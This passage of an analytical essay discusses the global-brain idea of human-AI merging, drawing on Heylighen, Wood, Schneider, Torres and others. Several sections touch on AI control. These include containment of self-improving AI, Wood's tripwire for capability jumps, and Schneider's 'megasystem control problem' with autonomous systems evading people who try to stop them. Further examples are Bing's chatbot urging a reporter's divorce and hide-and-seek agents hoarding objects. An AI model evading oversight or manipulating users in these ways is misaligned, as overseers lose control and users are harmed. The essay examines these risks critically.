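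In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen denies that a global organism would be totalitarian. He points out that biologists no longer think of organisms as rigid machines, and that collective intelligence comes from free interaction among autonomous parts. This is a fair correction of the old picture of society as a body with a ruler for a head. But cells in a healthy body also die on schedule for the good of the whole, and a cell that multiplies without restraint is cancerous. Cells cooperate in this way because they carry nearly identical genes and can reproduce only through the body, whereas people have no such built-in common interest.

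There may not be a single organism. Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, thinks it increasingly likely that separate, competing superorganisms will exist far into the future. Nation-states, the product of the latest transition on Last's list, do compete. Last has also become less interested in endless acceleration. In Philosophy Portal's 2025 essay *Technological Singularity as Idea*, he suggests that what looks like exponential growth may be the steep middle of an S-curve, which later levels off. A global society could then be very different from the present one without being infinitely intelligent.

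### Heylighen's reply to Chalmers

None of this would matter much if a machine could reach superintelligence on its own first, as in the intelligence explosion that Chalmers analyzed. Chalmers also considered running self-improving machines inside a simulated world sealed off from the real one, so people could study them safely.

Heylighen argued in 2012, in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, that a machine cut off from the world can't become far more intelligent, because intelligence, knowledge and values all come from acting in the world. The argument follows from his theory of evolution, in which knowledge accumulates because an environment eliminates whatever doesn't work. A sealed machine can rearrange what it already knows, but it can't find out which of its new ideas are mistaken. Nothing good or bad happens to it either, so it can't learn what is worth wanting.

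He adds a mathematical example to show that repeating an operation on its own results need not cause an explosion. Take the square root of 100, then the square root of the answer, and so on:

100, 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15, …

The numbers approach 1 but never pass it. Starting below 1 better illustrates a machine that improves itself, because the numbers then rise toward that limit: 0.01, 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75, 0.87, and so on. After the first few steps, each step adds less than the one before.

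But squaring can also be repeated. Starting from 10, it gives 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, and grows without limit. Starting from one half, it shrinks toward zero. So the example of taking roots shows what diminishing returns would look like, but not that AI will meet them. Only evidence about actual machines can settle whether improving an AI is more like taking roots or squaring.

The argument about acting in the world is better, but it also needs limits. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing only against itself. The rules of those games provided all the feedback it needed. Mathematics is similar, because a program can check a proof without any information from the outside world. In medicine, however, someone has to test whether a drug works. Heylighen's argument therefore holds for most, but not all, of what people want from a superintelligence.

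Even there, it shows only that an AI needs the world, not that it needs people. A machine could also use sensors, robots and automated laboratories to try things and see what happens. And almost nobody today is trying to build a superintelligence with no connection to the outside world.

### Ten thousand agents and no people

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* One agent working nonstop would take about a century to put in the same 880,000 hours.

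Heylighen's theory claims that higher intelligence will be distributed and that humans will be among its working parts. The Navier–Stokes result supports the first claim, since the intelligence that solved the problem was spread over thousands of agents, more like his network than one enormous mind. But it counts heavily against the second, because the agents were not people.

The recent rate of progress also counts against the square-root picture. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would have suggested a slowdown. For now the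 returns are not diminishing, though less than a year of faster progress can't rule out a later limit.

A defender of the global brain can reasonably reply that the human text the models learned from is the kind of trace Heylighen's theory describes. On this account, an AI model is what the network of trails became once a machine could read all of them, and the agents that solved Navier–Stokes were drawing on centuries of human mathematics. They may also have relied on much more recent work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people were still part of the process in an ordinary way, by having an idea that somebody else picked up.

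The reply establishes that people were needed to make the higher intelligence, but not that they are part of it. A body needs its heart for as long as it lives, whereas a pupil still knows algebra after the teacher retires. Human text increasingly looks like the teacher's contribution, at least in subjects where a machine can check its own answers.

People still have a role in gathering facts about the world that are hard to obtain, and in deciding what people should want. The second role looks more durable, because a network meant to serve human happiness will keep needing information about what makes people happy, however little of the calculating they do. But that role makes people the system's purpose, or its customers, which is somewhat different from the role Heylighen gave them when he compared them to neurons.

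### Goertzel's gradual change

Goertzel described a version of this problem in 2015, which he took from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. De Garis points out that matter can in principle compute vastly more than brains do. Any system that combines people and machines must therefore either limit its machines to keep the two in balance or let them grow until people do perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking. In the second case, the system is no longer human in any useful sense.

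Goertzel grants that de Garis has a point, but replies that humans have not made ants or bacteria obsolete. That is true, and it offers some reassurance that people would survive, although many larger animals have fared worse than ants. It doesn't support the idea that people would be parts of a higher intelligence, because ants play no part in human thought. Goertzel also makes the much more plausible and modest claim that people and early global brains may help to shape how superintelligence begins.

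His other argument, which he credits to Kurzweil, is about how the change would feel. A "machine takeover" sounds very different if people themselves become the machines, slowly enough to have "the feeling of transitioning to a new kind of humanity" rather than of giving way to something alien. Growing up is a mild version of this experience. An adult shares few opinions and hardly any abilities with the four-year-old they once were, but nobody thinks the adult took over from the child.

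A slow loss of control can feel like growth, just as growing up does, if each step is small and pleasant, so people could stop directing the result without noticing. The speed is also a problem. Goertzel expected the gap between human-level AI and the singularity to be well under Kurzweil's sixteen years, and he says the change might be gradual in form but fast in calendar time. Few people could grow into a new kind of humanity in, say, five years, particularly if most of the development happens in data centers. Goertzel does not guarantee that it would go well.

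Goertzel's later writing gives people a more definite place. He compares the mind of present-day society to that of a child too young for logic who has never encountered language or books. The next stage could be a "mindplex", a collection of minds that each keep their own goals and memories but can put thoughts directly into one another, or merge for a while and separate again. This would answer de Garis's objection only if the human members could keep up with the rest. Goertzel also warns that large technology companies and some governments are pushing for a singularity that they control, which would be very different from a network with nobody in charge.

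### Return to Eden

Heylighen thinks that within a few decades the global brain will have practical versions of four attributes that religions give to God. HuffPost (2014) summarized the technologies he expects to provide them.

| Attribute | What Heylighen means by it | Expected sources, as HuffPost lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Knowing everything needed to solve people's problems | AI, a web that machines can interpret, free online courses |
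| Omnipresence | Being available anywhere at any time | Connected objects, wearable or internal computers, cloud computing |
| Omnipotence | Providing any product or service at negligible cost | Robots, 3D printing, machines that assemble things from tiny parts |
| Omnibenevolence | Aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | Education, abundance, more contact between people |

The first three are exaggerations of things that already exist. The fourth is different in kind, and HuffPost calls it the hardest to justify. The argument for it is that people seem to become less violent and less competitive as they become richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. That may be true on average, but Germany in 1933 was among the best-educated countries in the world, and a correlation among past societies is weak evidence of what a machine-heavy network would aim at.

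Heylighen names four main dangers in this transition: failures that cascade through a world with too many connections, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through a passive and unnatural way of life, and a conservative backlash against overly rapid change. The first follows from his billiard-ball example, since a network that spreads good ideas everywhere will spread faults just as far. In July 2024, for example, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. He thinks precautions, including a "global immune system", could prevent the worst disturbances, but that nobody can predict exactly how much damage such disturbances would do.

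Heylighen still calls himself an optimist. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), he tells the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson that "bad news bias" hides how much coordination already works. Reporters cover wars and hurricanes but not the problems people solve. Science has been fully international for at least half a century. The UN's development reports, he says, show people living longer, growing richer and getting more education practically every year. The pandemic soon brought an exception, when the UN's 2022 report recorded the first two-year fall in its development index, but the long-term trend supports him.

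The optimism rests on a theory that local adjustments adapt the whole system. Each person or firm changes course when it runs into trouble with its neighbors, and since everyone is somebody's neighbor, the adjustments spread to everyone. In a market, for example, a shortage raises the price, which attracts new suppliers.

Wilson doesn't believe that local adjustment alone will make the whole system work well. Engineers know that they can't make a complex system work well by perfecting each part separately, and Heylighen agrees. But Wilson adds that nature is full of arrangements that are stable and bad. In some primate societies, the strong bully everyone else, and local adjustment keeps things that way. The parts of a beehive serve the hive because hives that worked well as a whole outlasted those that didn't. In Wilson's view, an invisible hand requires selection at the level of the whole.

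This is a serious problem for a global brain because a single planetary network, unlike a hive, has no rivals to compete with and no replacement if it fails. Heylighen replies that a system can change without dying, as Belgium does when it elects a new government. Wilson counters that most innovation in business comes from companies going under and new ones replacing them. Heylighen's example is more useful for a planet with no replacement, but it also weakens his case, because changing a government takes more than the kind of coordination ants achieve by following trails. Citizens have to notice that the old government is failing, agree on a procedure for removing it, and accept the result when they lose.

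## The case for solving human problems first

Heylighen expects the network to make people more cooperative as it grows. Other writers accept that a singularity is coming, and some look forward to it, but they doubt that technology alone will improve the people who use it. They want people and institutions to prepare. The futurist David Wood and the podcaster Nikola Danaylov want much of this preparation to happen before the singularity, while the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart wanted people to change along with their tools.

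### Before it is too late

In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of his book on what he calls the Singularity Principles, Wood ties the singularity to AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than people. He writes that once such AI exists, "it will likely be too late" to react.

Wood's principles are procedures more than virtues. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* sorts them into four areas: how to analyze the goals and likely outcomes of a technology, which features to want in it, how to develop it responsibly, and how to update and enforce the principles themselves. One example is Wood's "tripwire". He compares combining AI modules to piling up nuclear material, which is hazardous well before it reaches critical mass. He therefore argues that developers should check every addition in advance for the chance of a sudden jump in ability, and keep watching for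 warning signs afterwards. He admits that people disagree about which signs matter. According to the episode notes from London Futurists, Calum Chace, who hosts a podcast with Wood, was partly unconvinced by the book, and Wood agreed that the projects he recommends are hard.

In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, Wood also blames his fellow enthusiasts for putting people off the subject and describes seven of their faults. Some name an exact date, like the Bible scholars who expected the rapture in 1843. Some are certain of the outcome, hype a favorite method or company, or use "singularity" for several different ideas. Some play down the risks because they hope AI will cure aging in time to save particular people, and some oppose any regulation that might slow AI down.

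The seventh fault is to treat climate change and weapons of mass destruction as distractions, believing that superintelligence will deal with them. Wood replies that such threats could destroy society before advanced AI arrives, or kill millions of people even if society survives. They could also cause political struggles in which developers build the AI badly, so they should worry even someone who cares only about AI. But even Wood wants people to work on these threats in parallel with AI, rather than solve every human problem first.

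Danaylov comes closer to asking for that. In Singularity Weblog's *Technology is a Magnifying Mirror, Not a Crystal Ball*, he concludes that people can't fix technology "unless we fix ourselves first". By this he mainly means fixing the story people tell about themselves. In *Part I* of his book on the subject, Danaylov (2021) says that humanity lives and dies by its stories, not by facts. He expects AI to do similar damage if it adopts the human story of supremacy, dominance and godhood.

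Danaylov overstates the power of stories, since a virus infects people whatever they believe about it. But some beliefs come true because people hold them. If two AI companies each believe that the other will never slow down, neither will slow down. A different story would help, but only if both companies believed it. Mind Matters (2021) objected that he expected too much of future AI, though that objection is weaker now than it was then.

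### Improving people along with their tools

*Working Together* (Engelbart and Lehtman, 1988) divides what makes a group capable into a "tool system" and a "human system", which includes skills, customs, training and ways of organizing work. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, and Lehtman wanted the two systems to evolve in balance, rather than one before the other. They complained that society rewards technical progress while often ignoring its effects on people.

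The right practices for an organization depend on its tools. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, Engelbart (1992) gives the example of a mosquito as big as a person, which could not stand, fly or breathe. A large enough change of scale requires a different design, and he expected organizations to need one once their computers became vastly faster. Rules that suit a committee exchanging letters may be useless to one that directs ten thousand AI agents, and the first committee could hardly have worked out the new rules in advance.

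His own laboratory had trouble with this. The staff used the tools they were developing, so they had to learn new roles whenever the tools changed. Psychologists and social scientists joined the team as observers and helped the staff deal with the resistance to change they noticed in themselves. Most people would probably find such changes harder, since they didn't choose the tools.

In *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) also wanted organizations to get better at improving. He called an organization's ordinary work its A activity, efforts to improve that work its B activity, and efforts to improve B its C activity. As an invented example, suppose an organization scores 100 for capability and gains 2 points a year. A one-time improvement of 10 points in its ordinary work brings it to 130 after ten years, while doubling the yearly gain to 4 brings it to 140. If the yearly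 gain instead rises by a point each year, from 2 to 11, the score reaches 165. The example shows why he wanted more investment in C.

In *A Call to Action*, Engelbart warns that the world's problems are growing faster than people's combined ability to cope with them, which he calls their Collective IQ. But Collective IQ measures what a group can do and is little guide to the group's goals. A cartel with a higher Collective IQ, for example, would be better at fixing prices. Engelbart includes values in the human system without specifying which ones, and he closes by offering companies a competitive advantage.

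Wikipedia may be the best example of people and tools improving together. *Doug Engelbart, Human Systems, Tribes, and Collective Wisdom* (2018) describes it as a marriage of the two systems. Because anyone can undo a bad edit, Wikipedia's editors were able to work out most of their rules after the site opened.

John Smart, who studies accelerating change, asks for even less preparation. In his reply to Kurzweil in Tucker's collection, he calls people "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers" of what is happening, and asks them to face it openly and guide it as wisely as they can. If he is right about how little control people have, they can't delay the technology until they have improved. He doesn't say what wise guidance would involve.

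### One set of values or many

Wells hoped that shared facts would give humanity a common purpose. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) instead prefer many groups with different outlooks. Each outlook should consist of separable parts, so that a group can drop one belief without giving up the rest. Each group should also stay open to learning from its rivals.

Veitas and Weinbaum base their case for a world of many outlooks on evolution. A failed species does little harm to life as a whole, while a successful invention, such as the machinery for copying DNA, spreads to nearly everything that lives afterwards. In a world of many outlooks, failures would mostly stay inside the group that tried them, and successes would spread to other groups. They compare this to a ship lost in mid-ocean that sends out small boats in different directions. Many boats may never return, but the chance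 that at least one finds land is better than the ship's chance of finding it by following its single best guess.

They dismiss world government as one more layer of control. Instead, they propose that people form groups around shared outlooks and join or leave them freely. Groups that didn't want to cooperate could coexist. They base this idea on open-source software, such as the web server program Apache, which an informal group of eight programmers began in 1995. By 2013, it ran about half of the world's web servers.

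Software is an easy case because a programmer who dislikes a project can copy the code and start another. Neighbors who share a river don't have that option. Veitas and Weinbaum don't want governance to set norms such as protecting the weak from the powerful, but some people will need help to leave a group that doesn't want to let them go. Their world therefore needs at least one shared value, the right to leave, and somebody to enforce it.

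They consider education the most important catalyst and want it to teach dialogue and negotiation. They also want continuity, since they see the singularity as the latest part of a process that began with toolmaking some 2.5 million years ago. They promise that the growth of intelligence will continue, but say this does not guarantee a safe world for every individual.

Danaylov also prefers many stories to one. Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story* records his complaint that Kurzweil's ideas all converge on a single storyline. But Wood's discussion of beneficence shows that powerful AI makes differences harder to tolerate. He would like developers to build goodwill toward humans deep into advanced AI, but philosophers, poets, theologians and engineers would all define goodwill differently. People have long lived with that disagreement, but a single superintelligent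 AI would have to act on some definition, and the result would affect everyone.

### Who benefits, and who agreed

Fair distribution is the condition with the clearest reason for coming first. Workers have some power today because employers need them. On dw2blog, Wood describes a time when AI does almost every job better than people, and most people depend on the AI owners' willingness to share. Wood warns that after that, "leverage is gone".

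In *Technology Reveals Who We Are, Not The Future*, Danaylov doubts that abundance spreads by itself. Diamandis had promised that enough capital, technology and "the right people" could solve humanity's grand challenges, yet Danaylov recalls driving into Los Angeles in 2016 and seeing camps of homeless people. One road trip proves little, but California had plenty of capital and technology.

Sharing the technology may be dangerous. The science fiction writer Damien Broderick, also replying to Kurzweil in Tucker's collection, thinks cheap molecular factories might narrow the gap between rich and poor, but only if they can be prevented from making lethal weapons for "any child or psychopath". He also worries that well-fed young men with nothing meaningful to do might form gangs and fight each other.

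Wood takes his standard of consent from the science fiction writer David Brin, who says a good singularity would let people improve themselves "without anything being compulsory". Richard Eckersley, an Australian population health researcher, asks whether humanity as a whole has agreed to any of this. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in the kind of technical fixes Kurzweil champions, and about three-quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature. Eckersley thinks happiness comes mostly from close relationships and a sense of meaning, and he doesn't see what Kurzweil's future would add.

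Kurzweil replied that the telephone and the Internet serve this need for connection. That is a fair answer about happiness, but it doesn't address Eckersley's other point, that "we have made no such decision" to pursue this future. Eckersley doubts that people should want it at all, so he isn't really asking them to solve their problems first.

### The conditions compared

These writers rarely say how to tell whether a condition has been met. The tests below are therefore interpretations, meant to be the simplest that fit each author's aim.

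| Condition | Who states it | What would count as meeting it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI | Wood | Developers can detect and stop a dangerous jump in ability, and the AI keeps its goodwill toward people when it rewrites itself | Before AI exceeds people |
| Cooperation between states | Altman; Wood, who asks for coordinated action in general | States with advanced AI accept common limits and let others inspect them | Before AI exceeds people (Wood); Altman sets no order |
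| Tolerated differences | Veitas and Weinbaum; Danaylov | Groups with opposed values exchange ideas, and members can leave safely | Alongside (Veitas and Weinbaum); before AI (Danaylov) |
| Fair distribution | Wood; Danaylov | People without jobs have an income that the owners of AI can't take away | Before AI can do most jobs (Wood) |
| Education and judgment | Engelbart; Veitas and Weinbaum | Groups handle hard problems better with the new tools than they did without them | Alongside |
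| Consent | Brin, whom Wood quotes; Eckersley, for society as a whole | People can refuse without losing ordinary rights, and the public has a real say | Before each step |
| Containing failures | Veitas and Weinbaum | When one part fails, the others keep working | Alongside |
| Less danger from war and climate change | Wood | The risks fall while AI develops | Alongside |
| A purpose | Danaylov, who wants "our why before we get AI" | Danaylov gives no test | Before AI |

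Almost none of these writers sets a deadline for merging itself. Wood and Danaylov want human problems solved before powerful AI arrives. On Kurzweil's schedule, AI exceeds people some years before their brains connect to the cloud, so a society that met Wood's deadline would also be ready before that kind of merging. Missing the deadline would leave society with more urgent problems than brain implants.

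### The argument from enlargement

Together, these writers supply the parts of an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. Technology enlarges the motives people already have.
2. A joined system spreads faults quickly.
3. People can't undo some of the steps toward such a system.
4. So they should correct the faults before taking those steps.

The first premise is Danaylov's magnifying mirror, the idea that technology enlarges human motives. It enlarges good motives as well as bad ones; email, for example, carries disaster warnings as well as fraud. If it enlarged both equally, people would have as much reason to hurry as to wait. The case for waiting therefore depends on harm being easier than protection. Veitas and Weinbaum offer some support for this. They say that one person with public knowledge and fairly modest means could develop a lethal biological agent. Protecting everyone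 from it would take far more people and money.

This example also shows that moral improvement by itself can achieve little, and that locking up the dangerous materials would do more. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, would release such an agent if they could. If a moral revolution cut that number by nine-tenths, 800 would remain, and any one of them might be enough.

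Technology changes human motives as well as reflecting them. Veitas and Weinbaum point out that once clothes kept people warm, people began to use them to show status and taste. Merged minds would presumably develop new wants too, and nobody could correct any resulting faults before the merger.

There is better evidence for the second premise. Diseases travel by plane, and a small fall in a share price can frighten traders into selling until the market crashes. Connections also spread repairs, but Veitas and Weinbaum argue that a system becomes "blind" once events happen faster than it can process information. The remedy is mostly structural, though, because a faulty software update can shut down hospitals even when kind and sensible people run them. Veitas and Weinbaum recommend redundancy and variety, and they warn against responding to every shock with tighter control, which can make a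 system more rigid and weaker.

The premise also applies much more to a global brain than to a person whose implant connects only to a private AI system.

How much of the argument holds depends on the third premise, which is true of only some steps. People might never regain control of a superintelligent AI, and nobody could restore a brain destroyed by scanning. But people can put down a phone, and surgeons can remove many implants, even if some effects remain. Waiting also does irreversible harm, since people will die of diseases that better technology might have cured.

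Wood's examples of successful regulation show why irreversible steps are hard to regulate. He mentions safer cars, the end of leaded gasoline and the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In each case, governments acted after the harm was well under way. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. These cases show that rules can work alongside a technology when people have time to notice their mistakes, but not that governments can write good rules for a danger nobody has seen. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, but its regulators also learned a great deal from accidents.

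Veitas and Weinbaum face the same difficulty, because sending out many boats works only if no single boat can sink all the others. They advise people to avoid fatal errors, but trial and error is a poor way to find out which errors are fatal.

So the argument is a good reason to settle, before any irreversible step, whatever that step would make permanent, such as who controls an AI that nobody could later switch off. But it doesn't show why people should become better people in general before they use a brain implant.

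### Problems too vague to solve

Nobody could show that humanity had finished fixing itself. A government that took Danaylov's advice literally could therefore use it to justify waiting forever, while a company could declare that people were ready now and nobody could prove it wrong. Smart's request for wise guidance has the same weakness, and so does Wood's idea of goodwill toward humans until somebody defines it.

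Vague aims can still lead to precise rules. Governments required dairies to pasteurize milk because raw milk was making children ill, and an inspector could check whether a dairy had heated it. They did not have to agree first on what a good childhood was. A rule on "sound judgment" about implants could require surgeons to confirm that each patient can explain what data the device will send and to whom. Cooperation between states could mean letting one country's inspectors into another's data centers. It is much harder to think of an inspection for greed or intolerance.

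Veitas and Weinbaum make the largest demand. They say their vision needs "a fundamental transformation of the human psychological construct", and they believe that intelligence will provide the means for this as it escapes its biological limits. If they are right, people can't complete the transformation before they start merging with the network, because they will need the technology to do it.

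## The case against merging

Wood and Danaylov want people to prepare for the singularity. Critics of merging object to the aim, to the companies pursuing it, or to both. The philosopher Susan Schneider, of Florida Atlantic University, adds that many people have begun to merge without deciding to, just by using a phone.

### The Global Brain Argument

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, presents an argument with four premises:

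1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet, and it includes the leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
3. People who connect to this system become dynamical nodes in it.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

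She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain, whether or not they meant to.

A hyperintelligent AI can be either a superintelligence or what Schneider calls a savant system. Unlike a chess program, a savant system can handle many subjects, and it far outdoes people at some tasks but has faults that most adults don't. She finished the paper in January 2025 and had chatbots like GPT-4 in mind, which could write ten pages in seconds but also made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. Many researchers expect AI to match people at everything before it surpasses them. She thinks AI may skip that stage, because engineers would have to make a savant worse at its best subjects to bring it to human level. Since savants exist, she is confident that hyperintelligent AI does too.

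Schneider is also confident that people are becoming dynamical nodes, or d-nodes. A node is anything that supplies information to the system or computes for it. A camera that sends out footage of a beach is a one-way node, or u-node. A d-node also receives something back and changes as a result. Someone scrolling through TikTok is a d-node, because each pause gives the algorithm data on what holds their attention, and the next video affects how they feel and what they do. A brain implant would tighten this feedback loop, but Schneider thinks implants may never spread beyond medicine, and her argument doesn't depend on them.

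She is much less sure that a global brain exists. Her working definition is a complex adaptive system, like an economy, in which many parts adjust to one another and produce behavior that nobody planned. It would also draw on much of the internet and have many of a brain's abilities, such as memory, attention and prediction. Her example is a future "Alphabet Global Brain" that grows out of Google's search, email, maps and documents as the company connects them more closely. A worker whose office edits everything in Google Docs can't really opt out. Outsiders can't tell how well such services are integrated, and governments may have secret "shadow megasystems" that draw data from the public ones. She says only that, barring surprises, a global brain will exist within five to ten years if it doesn't already.

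Schneider doesn't separately defend the last premise, that connected people are *part* of the global brain, and its significance depends heavily on what "part" means. A shopper who buys bread sends a tiny signal to the economy, and prices then influence what the shopper buys next. That makes the shopper a d-node in the economy, but people don't find this alarming. Schneider doesn't claim that a global brain would be conscious, and she doubts that using a laptop is enough to extend a person's mind into the network. So her conclusion may be true without being bad news, depending on how strongly the system influences people and toward what goals.

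### Safe products and unsafe systems

Schneider distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organization controls, from an autonomous one, which sets goals and acts on them without continuous human oversight. The autonomous kind may behave in ways too complex for its owners to predict. She uses "autonomous" to mean only that it can act independently and perhaps get around people who try to stop it, not that it has beliefs or free will.

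Controlled and autonomous global brains pose different dangers. A state that controlled a global brain could use it to watch everyone, and people who knew this would behave accordingly, so an authoritarian government would want to keep tight control of it. But the system might become autonomous over time, and then even the government couldn't rely on it.

Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian call the problem of controlling such a system the megasystem control problem. A megasystem is a set of interconnected AI services, which can include the products of many companies. The older control problem concerns a single AI that outthinks its makers. Schneider compares concentrating on one product to studying a single bird to explain a flock. When an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage in 2023, Microsoft could change the chatbot because it owned it.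 But no company can change what happens between its chatbot and other companies' chatbots, because the products come from competitors, users try to subvert them, and nobody has authority over the whole system.

A much simpler case shows how this can happen. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price their copies of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 1.270589 times the other seller's price, and the other program set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Since

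1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268,

each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until a copy cost more than $23 million. Neither program could have done this alone. A price ceiling in either one would have prevented it, so work on individual products can help, but only if the engineers foresee how other products will react.

Schneider's own example is less convincing. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, teams of AI players stockpiled objects, which she counts as power-seeking. But OpenAI had trained the players to win, and hoarding boxes helped them do it. The game is good evidence that interacting AIs find tactics nobody programmed, but not that they want power. In an interview with Big Think, Schneider goes further and calls losing control of a megasystem "far more plausible" than a single AI going rogue.

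One reply is that people already live inside large systems that nobody controls. A speaker on Edge argues that companies and governments are already superintelligences with "a life of their own". He cites Ashby's law, a principle of cybernetics, which holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. No chief executive or president has nearly that many. Yet people have kept such systems tolerable with elections, courts and rules that stop trading when share prices fall too fast.

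That is a good reason not to panic, but a company depends on employees who can refuse an order, leak a document or quit, while an autonomous global brain might not need anyone's cooperation. Regulators also have to know what they are regulating. A stock exchange can halt trading because everyone knows which exchange it is, but Schneider thinks even specialists will struggle to tell where a megasystem begins and ends, because one app can serve several networks at once.

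### What the cell gives up

When parts join to form a whole, the whole gains abilities and the parts lose some of their freedom. Schneider calls that loss "dissolvence", a term she takes from Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier. In her example, a cell in an animal's body can no longer act as it could as an independent organism, but the body processes information more efficiently than separate cells could.

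For example, ten separate coins can land in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different arrangements of heads and tails. If something forces them all to land the same way up, only two arrangements remain. Each coin can still show heads or tails, but no longer independently of the others.

Heylighen uses the same step from cells to animals to explain how humanity might become something greater, while Schneider draws attention to its downside. She thinks a global brain might keep evolving toward more efficient information processing. If it does, it could gradually restrict what its human parts do, even if nobody wants to oppress them. An employee's odd hobbies and changes of mind make scheduling less efficient, but they may be much of what the employee values in life.

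The best reply is that people in every society already give up freedoms they would have under anarchy, as Schneider herself says. They usually gain more than they lose. A hermit can ignore traffic laws but can't play in an orchestra or see a dentist. Cells are a poor model for people, since a cell can't value what it has lost or enjoy what its cooperation lets the body do.

But people can judge whether the exchange is worthwhile only if they can still think for themselves. Traffic laws restrict driving without changing what drivers think of the laws. Schneider worries about chatbots that know a user's weaknesses, win the user's trust and use the persuasive methods of social media. Schools and families also shape what people believe, sometimes very strongly, but pupils usually know who is teaching them, and parents can ask what the school teaches. Someone connected to a megasystem may not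 know which companies or governments are influencing them, which makes it hard to allow for the bias.

People could also merge with one another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* objects that hive minds and pooled consciousness would reduce the number of human beings. If two people become one, nobody has died in the ordinary way, but there is one fewer person. Goertzel's "mindplex" avoids this as long as its members keep their own goals and can separate again. A mindplex they could not leave would be much harder to defend.

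### Merging by habit

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes having been an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres has since criticized it harshly, arguing in *The Nation* in July 2026 that the merge has already started in schools, friendships and workplaces, and that it serves the people promoting it.

Torres writes that students who rely on AI to think for them might experience its sudden loss as "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". People who turn to chatbots for company lose practice at friendship, and employers replace workers with cheaper AI subscriptions. Each change seems small, and people get used to it. Torres thinks this prepares them to accept the much larger change that technology leaders want, the replacement of biological beings with digital ones. In Torres's account, the rich will then upload their minds to escape a world they have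 damaged, leaving everyone else behind.

Torres grants that people have always combined themselves with technology. *Homo habilis* scraped meat from bones with stone tools, and people today have pacemakers and electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease. Torres objects only to technology that replaces the human condition instead of improving it. This distinction has to depend on what a device does to the person, since an electrode might treat a tremor today and connect a healthy brain to the cloud later. Torres doesn't say where improvement ends and replacement begins.

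Critics and promoters of merging partly agree on the facts. Altman, who also thought the merge had begun, observed in 2017 that "gradual processes are hard to notice". Torres and Schneider both compare people to a frog that fails to notice the water slowly heating, though Schneider adds in a footnote that real frogs apparently jump out.

Getting used to one technology doesn't commit people to accepting the next. Doctors have used in vitro fertilization since 1978, and millions of families are glad of it, but the public still doesn't accept cloning babies. Torres therefore needs a reason beyond habit to think that letting chatbots write essays will lead people to upload their minds.

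Torres also overstates what Altman wants. The article ends by claiming that, by Altman's own account, the best case is that most people will be enslaved and then eliminated. Altman presented the merge as the way to avoid conflict with machines. Torres predicts that most people would never get a place in the merge, and may be right, but Altman did not propose excluding them. ChatGPT also has 900 million weekly users by Torres's count, which suggests that the companies would rather sell to the masses than exclude them. They could do both by selling everyone products they come to depend on and reserving the most radical enhancements for a few.

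In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) says that some technologists would hand the world to AI even if humanity went extinct, but that most of the movement rejects this and wants its digital successors to be transformed human beings. People who can't or won't transform lose their place in the world either way, so the difference may not matter much to them.

Many users would find Torres's account condescending. They choose these tools for good reasons, and nobody tricked them into wanting what the tools provide. One of Torres's undergraduates says that AI frees pre-med students for internships, and a lonely person may want someone or something to talk to at three in the morning.

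Still, free choices can add up to a result that few people would have chosen. If nearly everyone in a pre-med class uses AI to save time, a student who refuses has less time for internships. All of them might prefer a class in which nobody used it, but none can bring that about alone. Competition could make merging hard to refuse in the same way. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), D. Scott Phoenix, who believes the merger is coming, told the audience at TED 2026 that a colleague will get a brain chip first and that "you'll hold out for a while" but eventually give in, because the advantages will be hard to compete with.

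Torres recommends boycotts, protests, regulation and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material that companies use to train AI. Hyperdimensional replies that limits on the technology would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. That concern is serious if the aim is to stop development everywhere, but it hardly applies to a university that brings back handwritten exams.

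### People as parts of a machine

Like Torres, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier knows the promoters well, because he helped invent virtual reality. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacks a set of beliefs he calls "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents think that people are only patterns of information, that inner experience is an illusion or a side effect, and that computers will soon transform life completely.

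Lanier finds a mistake of this kind in the Turing test. A computer may pass because it has become more like a person or because the person judging it has become more like a computer. He gives the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need because they know a simple program will raise their credit scores for it. He says they make themselves stupid so that the software will seem smart.

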